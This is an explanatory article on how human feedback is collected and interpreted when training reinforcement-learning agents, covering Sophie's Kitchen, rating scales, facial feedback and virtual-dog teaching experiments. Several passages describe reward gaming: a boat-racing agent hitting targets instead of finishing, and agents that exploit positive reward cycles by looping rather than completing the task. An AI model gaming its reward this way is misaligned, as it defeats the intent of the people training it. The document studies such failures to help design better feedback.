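# Human-computer interaction problems in training agents from human feedback

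## What a person's feedback is assumed to tell a learning agent

Methods for training from human feedback use people's judgments to teach an agent what counts as good behavior. An agent is a program or robot that chooses actions and learns. People press keys while a robot moves, or choose the better of two answers from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Engineers turn each judgment into data, which the usual learning algorithms treat as a measurement of what the person wants. Whether the data measures this depends on human-computer interaction: what people can see of the machine, which controls they have for responding to it, and how their behavior changes as they get to know it.

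### Reward, return and policy

Most of these methods build on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numbers called rewards. Rewards can be positive or negative, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might move along a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, with its charging dock on square 4. The robot's state is the situation in which it has to choose an action, in this case the square it occupies. It has two actions, a step left and a step right. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 10 and ends the run, while every other step earns 0. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and the best policy in this corridor is to go right everywhere.

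The robot cannot find that rule by comparing single rewards, since a step right from square 1 and a bump into the left-hand wall both bring 0. It has to compare what follows. The return is the total of future rewards, with later ones usually counted for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the reward for the coming step, R₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with this step's. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight from square 1 to the dock collects 0, 0 and 10, for a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If it first bumps into the wall twice, it collects the 10 two steps later, and the return drops to 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. The two runs would have equal returns if γ were 1. If γ were 0, a robot on square 1 would have no reason to move right, because the only reward in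 the corridor is more than one step away.

Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each action, which is the return the agent can expect after taking it. If a robot on square 2 will always go right after its next step, a step right is worth 9 and a step left about 7.3. The agent tries actions, some at random, corrects its estimates as it receives rewards, and shifts its policy toward the actions with higher values.

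### Two places for a person in the loop

*Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (Taylor, 2023) argues that reinforcement learning always involves people, even when the agent trains alone, because somebody has to choose the rewards. For many tasks, the reward is hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula could reward behavior that nobody intended. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a boat-racing agent that got the most reward by hitting special targets along the track instead of heading for the goal. Even when people can't program or demonstrate a task, they can often recognize when it is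 done well.

A person can watch an agent while it learns and give it feedback. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum has a "good" key and a "bad" key. The robot takes a step, the owner presses a key, and the software turns the press into +1 or −1. The algorithm adjusts the policy, and the robot takes its next step. In this setup, the owner is the trainer and the number is human reward. The dissertation *Learning from human-generated reward* defines the engineering problem as mapping the trainer's signals to some objective so that an agent maximizing it will generally do what the trainer desires.

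Training agents with human feedback is appealing partly because trainers need neither programming skill nor the ability to do the task themselves. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) add in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that agents starting from nothing often need hundreds to hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a robotic car cannot practice a thousand times on mountain roads. Live human reward came into use with the trainable software agents of the 2000s. An early one was Cobot, a program in a text-based chat community. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) report in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that Cobot received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users in five months. The training game Sophie's Kitchen and the training method TAMER followed within the decade.

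The other way is to collect judgments of recorded behavior and let a model stand in for the person:

1. The agent acts, and the software stores what it did.
2. Annotators, usually paid, look at stored samples and make comparisons, each a judgment that one piece of behavior or one answer is better than another.
3. Engineers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score new behavior.
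4. The agent learns from the predicted scores as if they were rewards, and its new behavior supplies fresh samples for comparison.

Christiano and colleagues applied this loop to large-scale reinforcement learning in 2017, because having people give reward live would have been far too expensive for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their annotators judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. Others then applied the loop to summarizing text, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to make a language model follow instructions in general. In that setting, the state is the text so far and the actions build up the answer. Forty contractors supplied sample answers and rankings, and the final stage then ran on about 31,000 prompts (the requests that a model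 has to answer) without any human labels. Paid workers are still part of the process. The system card that Anthropic published in 2026 for its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has a section on crowd workers next to the one on training data.

A trainer who presses the wrong key may see the robot misbehave a moment later and correct the mistake, but an annotator usually doesn't see the effects of a judgment. If many annotators share a bad habit, the reward model also applies it to behavior that no person has reviewed.

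### Six claims behind one number

The dock in the corridor is an ideal source of reward. It rewards only arrival, immediately and always by the same amount. When engineers replace the dock with the owner's two keys, they often leave the algorithm unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) stated the premise behind this practice, that reward from a person is compatible with the reward signal of ordinary reinforcement learning, and set out to test it. The premise combines six claims, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

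1. The signal judges past actions. The algorithm credits a reward to the agent's current state or to the action it has just taken, but people also comment on what should come next. A passenger who helps a driver back into a parking space calls "yes, yes, yes" and means "keep going". A learner that took every "yes" as praise for the last turn of the wheel would go on making that turn after the car needed to straighten out.

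2. Its values can be added up. The return is a sum, so ten rewards of 1 outweigh a single reward of 5. A restaurant guest may thank the waiter ten times for water and once, warmly, for the meal. Nobody concludes that the water mattered more, yet a waiter who maximized total thanks would spend the evening pouring. A sum also lets good and bad cancel out, and no number of thank-yous makes up for peanuts in the soup of a guest with an allergy.

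3. It arrives in time to be matched to an action. Working out which earlier action a piece of feedback was about is called credit assignment. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that a person's response always comes some time after the action, and that it may concern one moment or a whole stretch of behavior. A driving instructor says "too fast" about a bend just as the pupil, already on the straight, begins to brake. If the only clue is the clock, the rebuke lands on the braking.

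4. The same action always earns the same signal. A piano teacher applauds a beginner's halting scale in September and frowns at the same scale in March, because by then the pupil can do better. This is policy-dependent feedback, that is, feedback on an action that changes with how well the agent is currently behaving. A bored or tired teacher may change the signal as well, with no change in the pupil.

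5. It does not depend on the interface or on who gives it. One taxi passenger gives five stars to any ride that ends safely, since four would look like a complaint. Another keeps five stars for the best ride of the year. If the company replaces the stars with a thumb up or down, both passengers send the same thumb, and the company can no longer tell an ordinary ride from a superb one. The rating records the passenger's habits and the design of the form along with the ride.

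6. It reflects what the person wants. A customer ticks "very satisfied" while the plumber is still standing in the hall, partly out of politeness and partly because the boiler sounds fine. It fails that night. The customer wanted heat and rated a sound. Where many people supply the signal, it is also unclear whose wants it reflects. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

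Training methods rely on these claims to different degrees. Annotators who compare behaviors don't have to assign numbers, and those who judge recordings don't have to respond in real time. But the reward model still converts the comparisons into numbers, and the agent still adds those numbers up, so the method relies indirectly on the second claim. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, stress that costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing. On that view, converting preferences into rewards needs its own justification.

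Engineers usually model people as noisy but unbiased, an assumption that *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) disputes. The Boltzmann distribution is a common formula for such noise. It assumes that a person picks the better option most of the time, and more reliably the larger its advantage. Averaging feedback from many people corrects this kind of random error. If each of a hundred annotators independently presses the wrong key one time in ten, the majority will almost certainly be right. But averaging does not correct systematic error. If all hundred press a second too late, adding a hundred more who do the same will only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong action.

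Lindner and El-Assady want models of people that are personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert and a novice can judge different things. A doctor may assess a machine's advice more carefully than the user of a phone assistant does, and either may lose energy or motivation during a session. Lindner and El-Assady also concede that the main advantage of simple models is that they keep the learning problem tractable, and that more realistic ones will probably make it harder. It is therefore useful for someone building a system to ask how far its users depart from the simple model in each of these ways, and whether changing the algorithm or the interface would be the easier fix.

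### The display, the control and the person's adaptation

The vacuum's owner can judge the policy only by watching the robot from the sofa, while the robot decides from its own sensors. If a chair leg that the owner cannot see blocks the way, a sensible detour looks like dithering, and the owner presses "bad". The control also limits what the owner can express. It has only two keys, so "wrong way", "too slow" and "mind the cat" all reach the algorithm as −1, and an engineer who has only the log of key presses cannot tell them apart afterwards.

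In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe two-way communication between person and agent, with a conflict in each direction. People benefit from expressive ways of saying what they know, but the algorithm needs input that it can translate into an update. The agent's explanations should be faithful to how it works, but making them understandable means leaving things out. Metz and colleagues therefore tie the meaning of each piece of feedback, such as a key press, to the conditions under which it arose: what the person knows, how exhausted they are, which information and controls the interface offers, and what state the agent is in.

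People also adapt to the agent they are training. For example, an owner who notices that pressing the "bad" key never makes the robot turn back may stop pressing it. After that, the absence of "bad" is no longer evidence of approval, even though the software has not changed. Because the trainer's behavior and the agent's policy affect each other, an engineer cannot measure the trainer's behavior once and treat the result as fixed.

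*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that much research covers how agents can learn from people, but less covers how users can tell whether their feedback improved the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the interface crucial to collecting preference data, but says its design is more an art than a science because the effects of subtle changes are not well studied. For robots that work alongside people, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a trade-off in which more feedback helps training but takes the person's time and concentration. It also says that the value of each signal depends on its correctness and timing. A designer may therefore gain more by choosing carefully which moments to ask about than by asking more often.

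## Choosing what people can say to the agent

A feedback channel lets a person send one kind of message to an agent. The owner of the robot vacuum has one channel, with two messages, "good" and "bad". An owner who wants to say something else can either keep quiet or press one of the two keys and hope it helps. Experiments with a cooking game in 2006 showed that many people send one of the available messages anyway.

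### Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz and colleagues built the game Sophie's Kitchen to study how untrained people teach. The player trains a simulated robot named Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To bake the cake, Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring a reward of −1 and end the attempt. The objects' positions and contents give about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each.

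Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of every action a in every state s. After each action, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward and s′ is the new state. The "max" term is the estimate for the best action in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Thomaz and colleagues used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. If all estimates are still 0 and the player sends a reward of 1, the estimate for Sophie's last action rises to 0.3. Sophie then picks at random among the actions with the highest estimates.

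The player sends rewards with the mouse. Dragging up makes a green bar grow, dragging down makes a red bar grow, and releasing the button sends a number between −1 and 1. A player who starts the drag on an object marks the reward as being about that object. The learning algorithm does not use this mark and treats every reward as a comment on the whole situation. Thomaz and colleagues included the mark only to find out what players were trying to say.

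Eighteen people played, earning $5 to $10 depending on how well Sophie could bake alone at the end, and 17 succeeded in teaching the task. The instructions said that players could only give feedback, not tell Sophie what to do. Even so, eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. Thomaz and colleagues then looked at a more telling case, in which Sophie faces a shelf holding an empty bowl or tray. No correct sequence of steps would justify praising an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, so a reward for one makes sense only as a request to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards.

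As in the parking example, the algorithm treats such a request as feedback on the last action. If Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf, a reward for the bowl makes Sophie more likely to put the spoon down again.

Some of the rewards for an empty bowl may not have been requests. Some players told interviewers they had used object rewards to point out the next object, but others said they had never understood how Sophie used these rewards, and may just have been trying out the control. Many correctly noticed that object rewards "did not seem to be working" and gave up on them during the game.

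Players also seem to have used the mouse to encourage Sophie. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most players gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie still got most things wrong. In a later version of the game, players could aim a reward at Sophie itself instead of at the kitchen. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article on these experiments, the numbers of positive and negative rewards then evened out. That would fit with some of the earlier praise being encouragement rather than a judgment of the cooking.

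### A second channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal redesigned the game to give guidance its own control. Guidance is a message about what the agent should do next, as opposed to a judgment of what it did. In the new version, a right click draws a yellow square around an object and means "pay attention to this". The left button still sends rewards, but players can no longer attach them to objects. Each step of training now runs as follows:

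1. Sophie pauses for 1.5 seconds so that the player can mark an object.
2. If the player marks one, Sophie picks at random among the actions that involve it. If not, Sophie goes by the estimates, as before.
3. Sophie carries out the action and waits briefly for a reward.
4. The algorithm updates the estimate for that action with the formula above.

The yellow square affects only which action Sophie tries. It does not enter the formula, so the player still has to judge the result, and a mistaken click wastes a step but does not wrongly raise the estimates.

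Thomaz first personally trained ten agents with each version on a shortened task. With guidance, agents needed 39% fewer actions on average, about 93 instead of 152. Guidance helped ordinary players more. The 17 who could only give rewards needed 28.5 attempts and 816 actions on average, while the 11 who could also give guidance needed 14.6 attempts and 368 actions. Sophie also visited fewer different states with guidance, about 63 instead of 124.

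With guidance, failed attempts dropped from 18.9 to 11.8 per player, but mainly because training ended sooner. A larger share of attempts failed with guidance, about 81% against 66% without it. For a real robot that could break things, guidance therefore probably wouldn't make each attempt safer.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Both groups were small. Thomaz and Breazeal recruited additional people for the guidance version and gave them different instructions, instead of dividing one pool of players at random, so the groups may have differed in more than the yellow square. The counts also leave out waiting time, and 368 pauses of 1.5 seconds add up to about nine minutes. Still, the difference is large, and Thomaz's own sessions showed a difference in the same direction, although she was not a neutral tester because she is an expert who designed the game.

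### Nine ways in which feedback can differ

Reward and guidance are only two of the messages a person might send an agent. Metz and colleagues reviewed 141 papers and derived nine dimensions for describing human feedback.

| Dimension | Alternatives | What the robot's owner might do |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Judge, instruct, describe, or send no deliberate message | Criticize the cleaning, ask for another cleaning product, explain how to treat wood, or wince |
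| Expression | Explicit or implicit | Tap a rating in an app, or sigh |
| Engagement | Speak up unasked, or answer a question | Interrupt the robot, or fill in a rating that it asks for |
| Target relation | One thing by itself, or compared with another | Call the dusting careless, or better than last time |
| Content level | A particular event, a general feature, or the person's own situation | Rate one action, ask for the yellow tablecloth in summer, or mention poor eyesight |
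| Target actuality | Something observed, or something imagined | Complain about the wet carpet, or describe a dry route |
| Temporal granularity | One action, a stretch, a whole task, or behavior in general | Comment on one fold, one shirt, the laundry, or the robot's work as a whole |
| Choice set size | Two options, several, or no fixed limit | Give a thumb up, give a 5 out of 10, or push the robot's arm |
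| Exclusivity | The only source of learning, or one among several | Be the sole teacher, or share the job with the family and the robot's sensors |

Intent matters most for software design because it determines which part of the learning process should use a message. A judgment can change the estimated value of an action the agent has taken. An instruction can change the agent's next action, as in the second version of Sophie's Kitchen. A description can apply to situations the agent has never encountered.

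Target actuality limits what the agent can learn. People who can only judge what they have observed have to wait until the agent does something worth approving. If the robot never opens the dishwasher, its owner cannot praise it for loading the plates. An instruction or a demonstration avoids this problem, but the person then has to imagine the right behavior, which takes more thought than recognizing it.

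Temporal granularity affects how much the agent can learn from a complaint. If someone says "bad" after a robot has been tidying for ten minutes, they could mean any of a hundred actions. Feedback on every action would be clearer, but few owners want to supervise a robot that closely. Engagement raises a related problem, because silence is less informative when people give feedback only if they feel like it than when the robot has just asked them a question.

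For the size of the choice set, Cui, Koppol and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, use a measure called information gain. This is the amount by which an answer can be expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty:

information gain = H(before) − expected H(after), with H = −Σ p log₂ p

H is the uncertainty in bits, and p runs through the probabilities the learner gives each possibility. Suppose a robot is holding a mug that is equally likely to belong in any of eight cupboards. Its uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It tries one cupboard, and the owner presses a key. The answer is "good" with probability 1/8, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise seven cupboards remain, with an uncertainty of about 2.8 bits. On average, the key press provides only 0.54 bits. Pointing at the right cupboard provides all 3 bits,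 while trial and error would take between four and five key presses on average.

This arithmetic assumes that people answer correctly. Cui and colleagues stress that the form of the question also affects how well people can answer it. If a robot shows its teacher two equally bad ways of gripping a box and asks which is better, the teacher may struggle to choose and has no way to describe a better one.

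### Approval and scores

Binary approval is the easiest feedback to give because it takes one key press, but it leaves out why the person approves or disapproves and how strongly. Scores add the degree, but the person has to settle on a scale and stick to it, and the step from 3 to 5 may not mean as much to that person as the step from 5 to 7. Engineers have mostly preferred binary approval because they considered scores too noisy.

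*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) tested that belief with 90 real crowd workers. Each worker watched 200 three-second clips, each showing one movement of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated the clips "good" or "bad", and the other half rated them from 0 to 10. Without telling the workers, the researchers made the last 100 clips a repeat of the first 100 to see how consistently each person rated them.

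Workers with two buttons gave the same verdict again for 76.3% of the clips. Workers with the scale repeated their exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within two points of it 77.7% of the time. Coming within two points is a slightly stricter test than matching buttons, because random numbers from 0 to 10 would pass it about 40% of the time, while random button presses would match half the time. Both groups took just under 30 minutes on average.

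People differed from one another more when they used the scale than when they used the two buttons. A typical worker's scores differed significantly in pattern from those of 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for the buttons. Scores also changed more over time. On the scale, 27 of 45 workers rated the repeated clips significantly differently as a set, compared with 15 of 45 for the buttons. An engineer who pools raw scores from several people is therefore combining numbers that those people used differently.

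Yu and colleagues then trained a separate agent on each worker's stored judgments and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on raw scores, with 5 subtracted so that low scores became negative, did slightly worse on average than those trained on "good" and "bad". The researchers then passed the scores through a filter named STEADY, which sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group and weights each score by its position within the two groups. An 8 from someone who mostly gives 9s and 10s can then count as criticism. With this filter, agents trained on scores earned 4.22 points more return on average than those trained on "good" and "bad".

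So scores can convey more than approval if the software first infers what each person means by them. But the workers judged recorded clips, so they could not adapt their scores to an agent's reactions.

### Advice, corrections and demonstrations

Action advice names the next action, as in "move left". It conveys more than a verdict because it rules out every other action at once. But the person has to know the right action and name it in time, and "left" may mean the person's left or the robot's. Wrong advice also does visible damage if the agent follows it faithfully.

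*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) introduces a way to combine such advice with reinforcement learning. It compares this method with Policy Shaping, in which people only mark behavior as right or wrong, in simulations and an experiment with real people. With advice, the agent could collect more reward and its teachers could be less frustrated. Because the two agents ran on different algorithms, the result does not isolate the effect of the type of input, but a designer has to choose the input and the algorithm together anyway.

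People may like giving advice partly because they can see it work. A follow-up, *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, cites an earlier finding that teachers' satisfaction was closely related to how quickly the agent responded and whether it followed the advice. That finding came from a task in which the agent could observe everything and mistakes reduced the score. Another trial with real people, *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compared judging past actions with recommending new ones. People who made recommendations thought that the agent followed their advice better and that their advice was more accurate. These are people's opinions of their own teaching, and someone whose advice the agent obeys at once may well think the advice is accurate even when it is poor.

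A correction improves on something the agent did badly. For example, the owner might pull the robot's arm away from a vase while it is dusting. This shows both what was wrong and what would have been better, but the owner has to work out an improvement and often has to act fast. Corrections fail when the software infers too much from them. The owner's tug shows that the new path is better than the old one, but not that it is the best path, and the exact angle of the elbow probably means nothing.

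In a demonstration, the person performs the task from the beginning. Demonstrations can show the agent behavior it would be unlikely to find by chance, such as folding a fitted sheet. They also require the most from people, who need time, skill and a way to move the robot or show it their own movements. Many learning methods treat a demonstration as ideal, although the person may be clumsy with the controls. Even a flawless demonstration doesn't show the agent how to recover from a mistake.

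### Descriptions and combinations

A verbal description can cover many situations at once, such as when the owner says that wooden surfaces need a special cleaner. But the owner has to put a habit into words and think of the exceptions, and the software has to recognize wooden surfaces in its camera images. A description that leaves out an exception will fail in that case. For example, an owner who says that cups go in the cupboard may not have been thinking of the half-full one on the desk.

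*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in simulations. Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally produced better agents than ratings, comparisons, demonstrations or corrections, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Comparisons, the usual choice for language models, had no general advantage. A program, rather than people, generated up to 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback for ten tasks, including walking and highway driving. It used each task's true reward and agents that had already mastered the task. The researchers then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and an agent on each reward model. When they added random errors to the feedback, descriptions also tended to be less affected than ratings and comparisons.

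These simulated descriptions have little in common with spoken sentences. The program grouped similar moments of behavior and gave each group the average of its true rewards. A person would have to look at thousands of typical moments and assign the right number to each to do the same. A simulated rating, by contrast, was a single number from 1 to 10 for up to 50 steps of behavior. Descriptions may have done better largely because they contained finer information, which people would find hard to supply. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect in practice. Their simulated errors were also random, so the ranking might change with people who all err in the same direction.

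The same simulations suggest that offering every type of feedback at once may not be best. When the researchers averaged the predictions of all six reward models, the resulting agent did as well as one trained on the best single type in one running task. In a walking task, it did no better than the average single-type agent, and sometimes worse. Early trials suggested that a few well-chosen types work better together than all six.

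Offering several channels has another benefit, because a person's choice of channel is also evidence of what they want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot heading for a patch of lava, where a person can either correct its route or switch it off. A robot that considered why the person chose one over the other could rule out more wrong ideas about what the person wanted than a robot that considered only the correction or shutdown itself. The advantage was larger when the person chose more deliberately, and it disappeared when they chose at random.

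### Facial expressions and other unintended signals

People give a machine implicit feedback when they frown or smile at it without meaning to teach it. This feedback takes no extra effort, and a robot with a camera can record it all day. But it is hard to interpret, because a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. The smile may also come after an event or in anticipation of it, and may have nothing to do with the robot.

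Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested whether an agent can learn from people's facial reactions. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care. They knew the camera was recording their reactions for research, but not that an agent would learn from those reactions.

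The six researchers first tried the job themselves. Each watched the viewers' faces next to a disguised version of the game and guessed how the three kinds of event ranked in value. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did so convincingly. The faces contained information about the ranking that most of the researchers could not reliably extract.

A neural network then learned to predict the reward from facial movements and head motion around each event. Its input did not include the game, so that others could use the network for different tasks. On recordings held back from training, it ranked the events significantly better than chance. In a live test with ten new people, the agent used their faces to update its estimate of the rewards as it drove. It did better than an agent moving at random in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favoring a ranking that leads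 to the best behavior. The researchers also applied the network to videos of 14 people watching a robot sort cans for recycling. When they pooled all the viewers' reactions, the resulting ranking of the robot's attempts agreed fairly well with the true one, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These results show that faces carry some usable information under favorable conditions. The viewers sat in a quiet room with money at stake and nothing else to look at, and random driving is an easy baseline to beat. At home, people cook, talk and look at their phones while the robot works, so the software would first have to determine whether a frown is a reaction to the robot. Cui and colleagues also warn that the network may misread groups of people who were rare in its training data, and that companies could use the same technique to record reactions to advertising or political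 messages without consent. People who know that the robot is watching their faces can also fake or exaggerate their expressions.

### A choice for a household robot

A robot that arrives in a new home may already be able to grip and carry things, but the family still has to teach it where they keep things and which ones it must leave alone. The robot's designer can use a camera, a microphone, a touch screen and an app for this, but the family will put up with only a little teaching.

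The most common gap in the robot's knowledge is where things go. Teaching this through judgments would be slow, as with the eight cupboards, so the designer should let people point. When the robot picks up an object it has not put away before, it pauses, and the owner can tap a place on a picture of the kitchen. As in Sophie's Kitchen, the tap decides what the robot tries next and does not count as praise. If the robot pauses once per new object rather than before every movement, 30 new dishes add 45 seconds to the first evening.

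Two buttons are a better start than a scale from 0 to 10 for judging what the robot has done. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, scores helped only after the filter had adjusted them to each person, and the filter needed a person's first 20 scores to set up its two groups. A family of four might take weeks to give enough scores. The designer could reconsider the scale if the app can tell family members apart and they rate often.

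The robot needs a separate stop button. If the only way to halt a robot carrying a wobbling stack of plates is to press "bad", the software will mix up emergencies with mild complaints. A stop button also makes the person's choice between stopping and correcting the robot informative. If an owner stops the robot when they could have redirected it by tapping another cupboard, they probably have a concern beyond the choice of cupboard.

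Speech suits general rules, because a person can keep every crystal glass out of the dishwasher with one instruction. Since the robot may misinterpret a rule and then apply it for months, it should display its interpretation on the screen, with pictures of the objects it would apply the rule to, and wait for confirmation. The designer can reserve demonstrations for the few jobs that people find easier to do than to explain, such as folding towels the way this family likes them. The designer should leave out facial expressions, because they would require a camera on the family and its guests, and the evidence for using them comes from people who were fully attentive.

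The software should also store taps, judgments, stops and rules separately, along with what the robot was doing at the time, so that the designer can later undo a wrong interpretation. A trial in a few homes can then show which controls people use. If people try a control and then stop using it, as Sophie's players did with object rewards, the designer should first check whether it has any effect that people can see.

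## Deciding whether rewards are sums to maximize or messages to interpret

After choosing the buttons, a designer has to decide how the software should use each press. It can treat every "good" as a reward and look for the behavior that earns the most reward over time, as reinforcement learning normally does. Or it can treat "good" as a message that the agent has just done the right thing. If the agent makes only a single choice, such as which of two levers to pull, both readings lead to the same behavior. They lead to different behavior when one action leads to another, because an agent that maximizes total reward may earn more by undoing a praised step and repeating it.

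### A loop that pays

Suppose the robot vacuum is back in its corridor, whose squares are now A, B, C and the goal, where the dock is. The owner presses "good" for each step toward the dock, which gives the robot +1, and does nothing when it steps back, which gives it 0. Each run, or episode, ends when the robot reaches the dock, and it receives no rewards after that. The owner judges every step correctly.

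On square C, the robot can finish and collect 1. It can also step back to B for 0, return to C for 1, and only then finish for another 1. The return for this detour is

0 + γ × 1 + γ² × 1 = γ(1 + γ)

which exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.618. A robot that gains from the detour once will gain from it again when it is back on C, so its best policy is never to dock. Going back and forth forever has a return of

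γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

A loop like this, which returns to its start with a net gain in reward, is a positive reward cycle. The owner can try to break it with a penalty p for every backward step. The loop still yields a net gain as long as p is smaller than γ + γ² − 1.

| γ | Return for finishing from C | Return for going back and forth forever | Penalty per backward step at which the loop stops paying |
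|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | None needed |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 | 0.97 |

At γ = 0.9, an owner who presses "bad" (−1) for two out of three backward steps imposes an average penalty of 0.67 per backward step, and the robot still has no reason to dock. The owner could instead give a larger reward for docking, but it would have to exceed the return for going back and forth, which at γ = 0.99 is nearly 50 ordinary presses.

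Engineers ran into such loops in the 1990s, in rewards they had programmed themselves. In 2012, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* connected the loops to rewards given by people.

### Teaching virtual dogs

The owner in the corridor is invented, and real people might avoid the loop. Psychologists have good reason to expect people to teach through incentives, since the tendency to repeat what is pleasant is basic to their theories of learning. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) compare this tendency's role in psychology to that of gravity in physics. Someone who thinks a dog is trying to collect treats should make sure it cannot earn them by dawdling, but someone who uses treats to tell the dog "that was right" does not have to worry about this.

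*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used positive reward cycles to tell these two kinds of teacher apart. In the first experiment, 39 online workers with usable data trained a "school" of 24 virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each dog had to reach the house in the top right corner by walking up the left side and along the top, avoiding the four garden tiles. The workers saw every possible step once, each time with a different dog, and responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

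The workers then said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to no feedback at all. For example, 25 of the 39 thought that a dog would rather have two scoldings and two praises than nothing. Ho and colleagues counted a loop that cut through the garden, and so included punishments, as a positive reward cycle only if the worker's answers implied that the dog would prefer the loop's feedback to none. They also counted walking back and forth on the path if both directions had earned positive feedback. By this test, 36 of the 39 workers had created at least one positive reward cycle. In a second test, the researchers used only the slider values to compute the best policy for an agent with γ = 0.99. For 38 of the 39 workers, that policy followed a cycle.

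The mixture of treats and words on the slider might have confused people, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 others. Half could give only physical feedback, from a shock to a treat, and half could give only verbal feedback, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

Most workers in the first experiment followed one of two styles. Fifteen signaled correct actions by rewarding steps along the right route and punishing the others. Sixteen marked permitted places by rewarding any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, and punishing steps into the garden. Eleven of these sixteen had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so most of them knew that the dog had a destination. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest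 later. For an agent that collects rewards, this style is even more misleading than the owner's in the corridor, because the agent earns rewards for steps in both directions.

### When the learner improves, and when it exploits the loop

A teacher who sees a dog master the route might stop rewarding every step, and the loop would disappear by itself. In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog for eight game days. Ho and colleagues had fixed the dog's behavior in advance, so it improved regardless of people's feedback. It walked the perfect route on days 6 and 7, and on day 8 it walked a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden. Nobody rated the dog as completely unresponsive to their feedback. On average, people still gave the loop a positive total reward of +0.67.

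In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average total reward for the loop was then 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Rewards for correct steps along the way had shrunk but were still clearly positive. People do give less praise over time, but the total for this loop fell to near zero only after a week of perfect behavior. An agent that collects rewards would probably never have behaved perfectly for that long, because it would have discovered the loop first.

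The third set of experiments used programs that actually learned. Each of its three versions had 180 participants, who each trained one of six programs for ten game days of at most ten steps. Four of the programs treated feedback as rewards to collect, and two used it to infer which behavior the participant wanted. In the first version the dog took a random step 20% of the time, and in the second it never did. The third version replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet, and participants could only scold or praise him.

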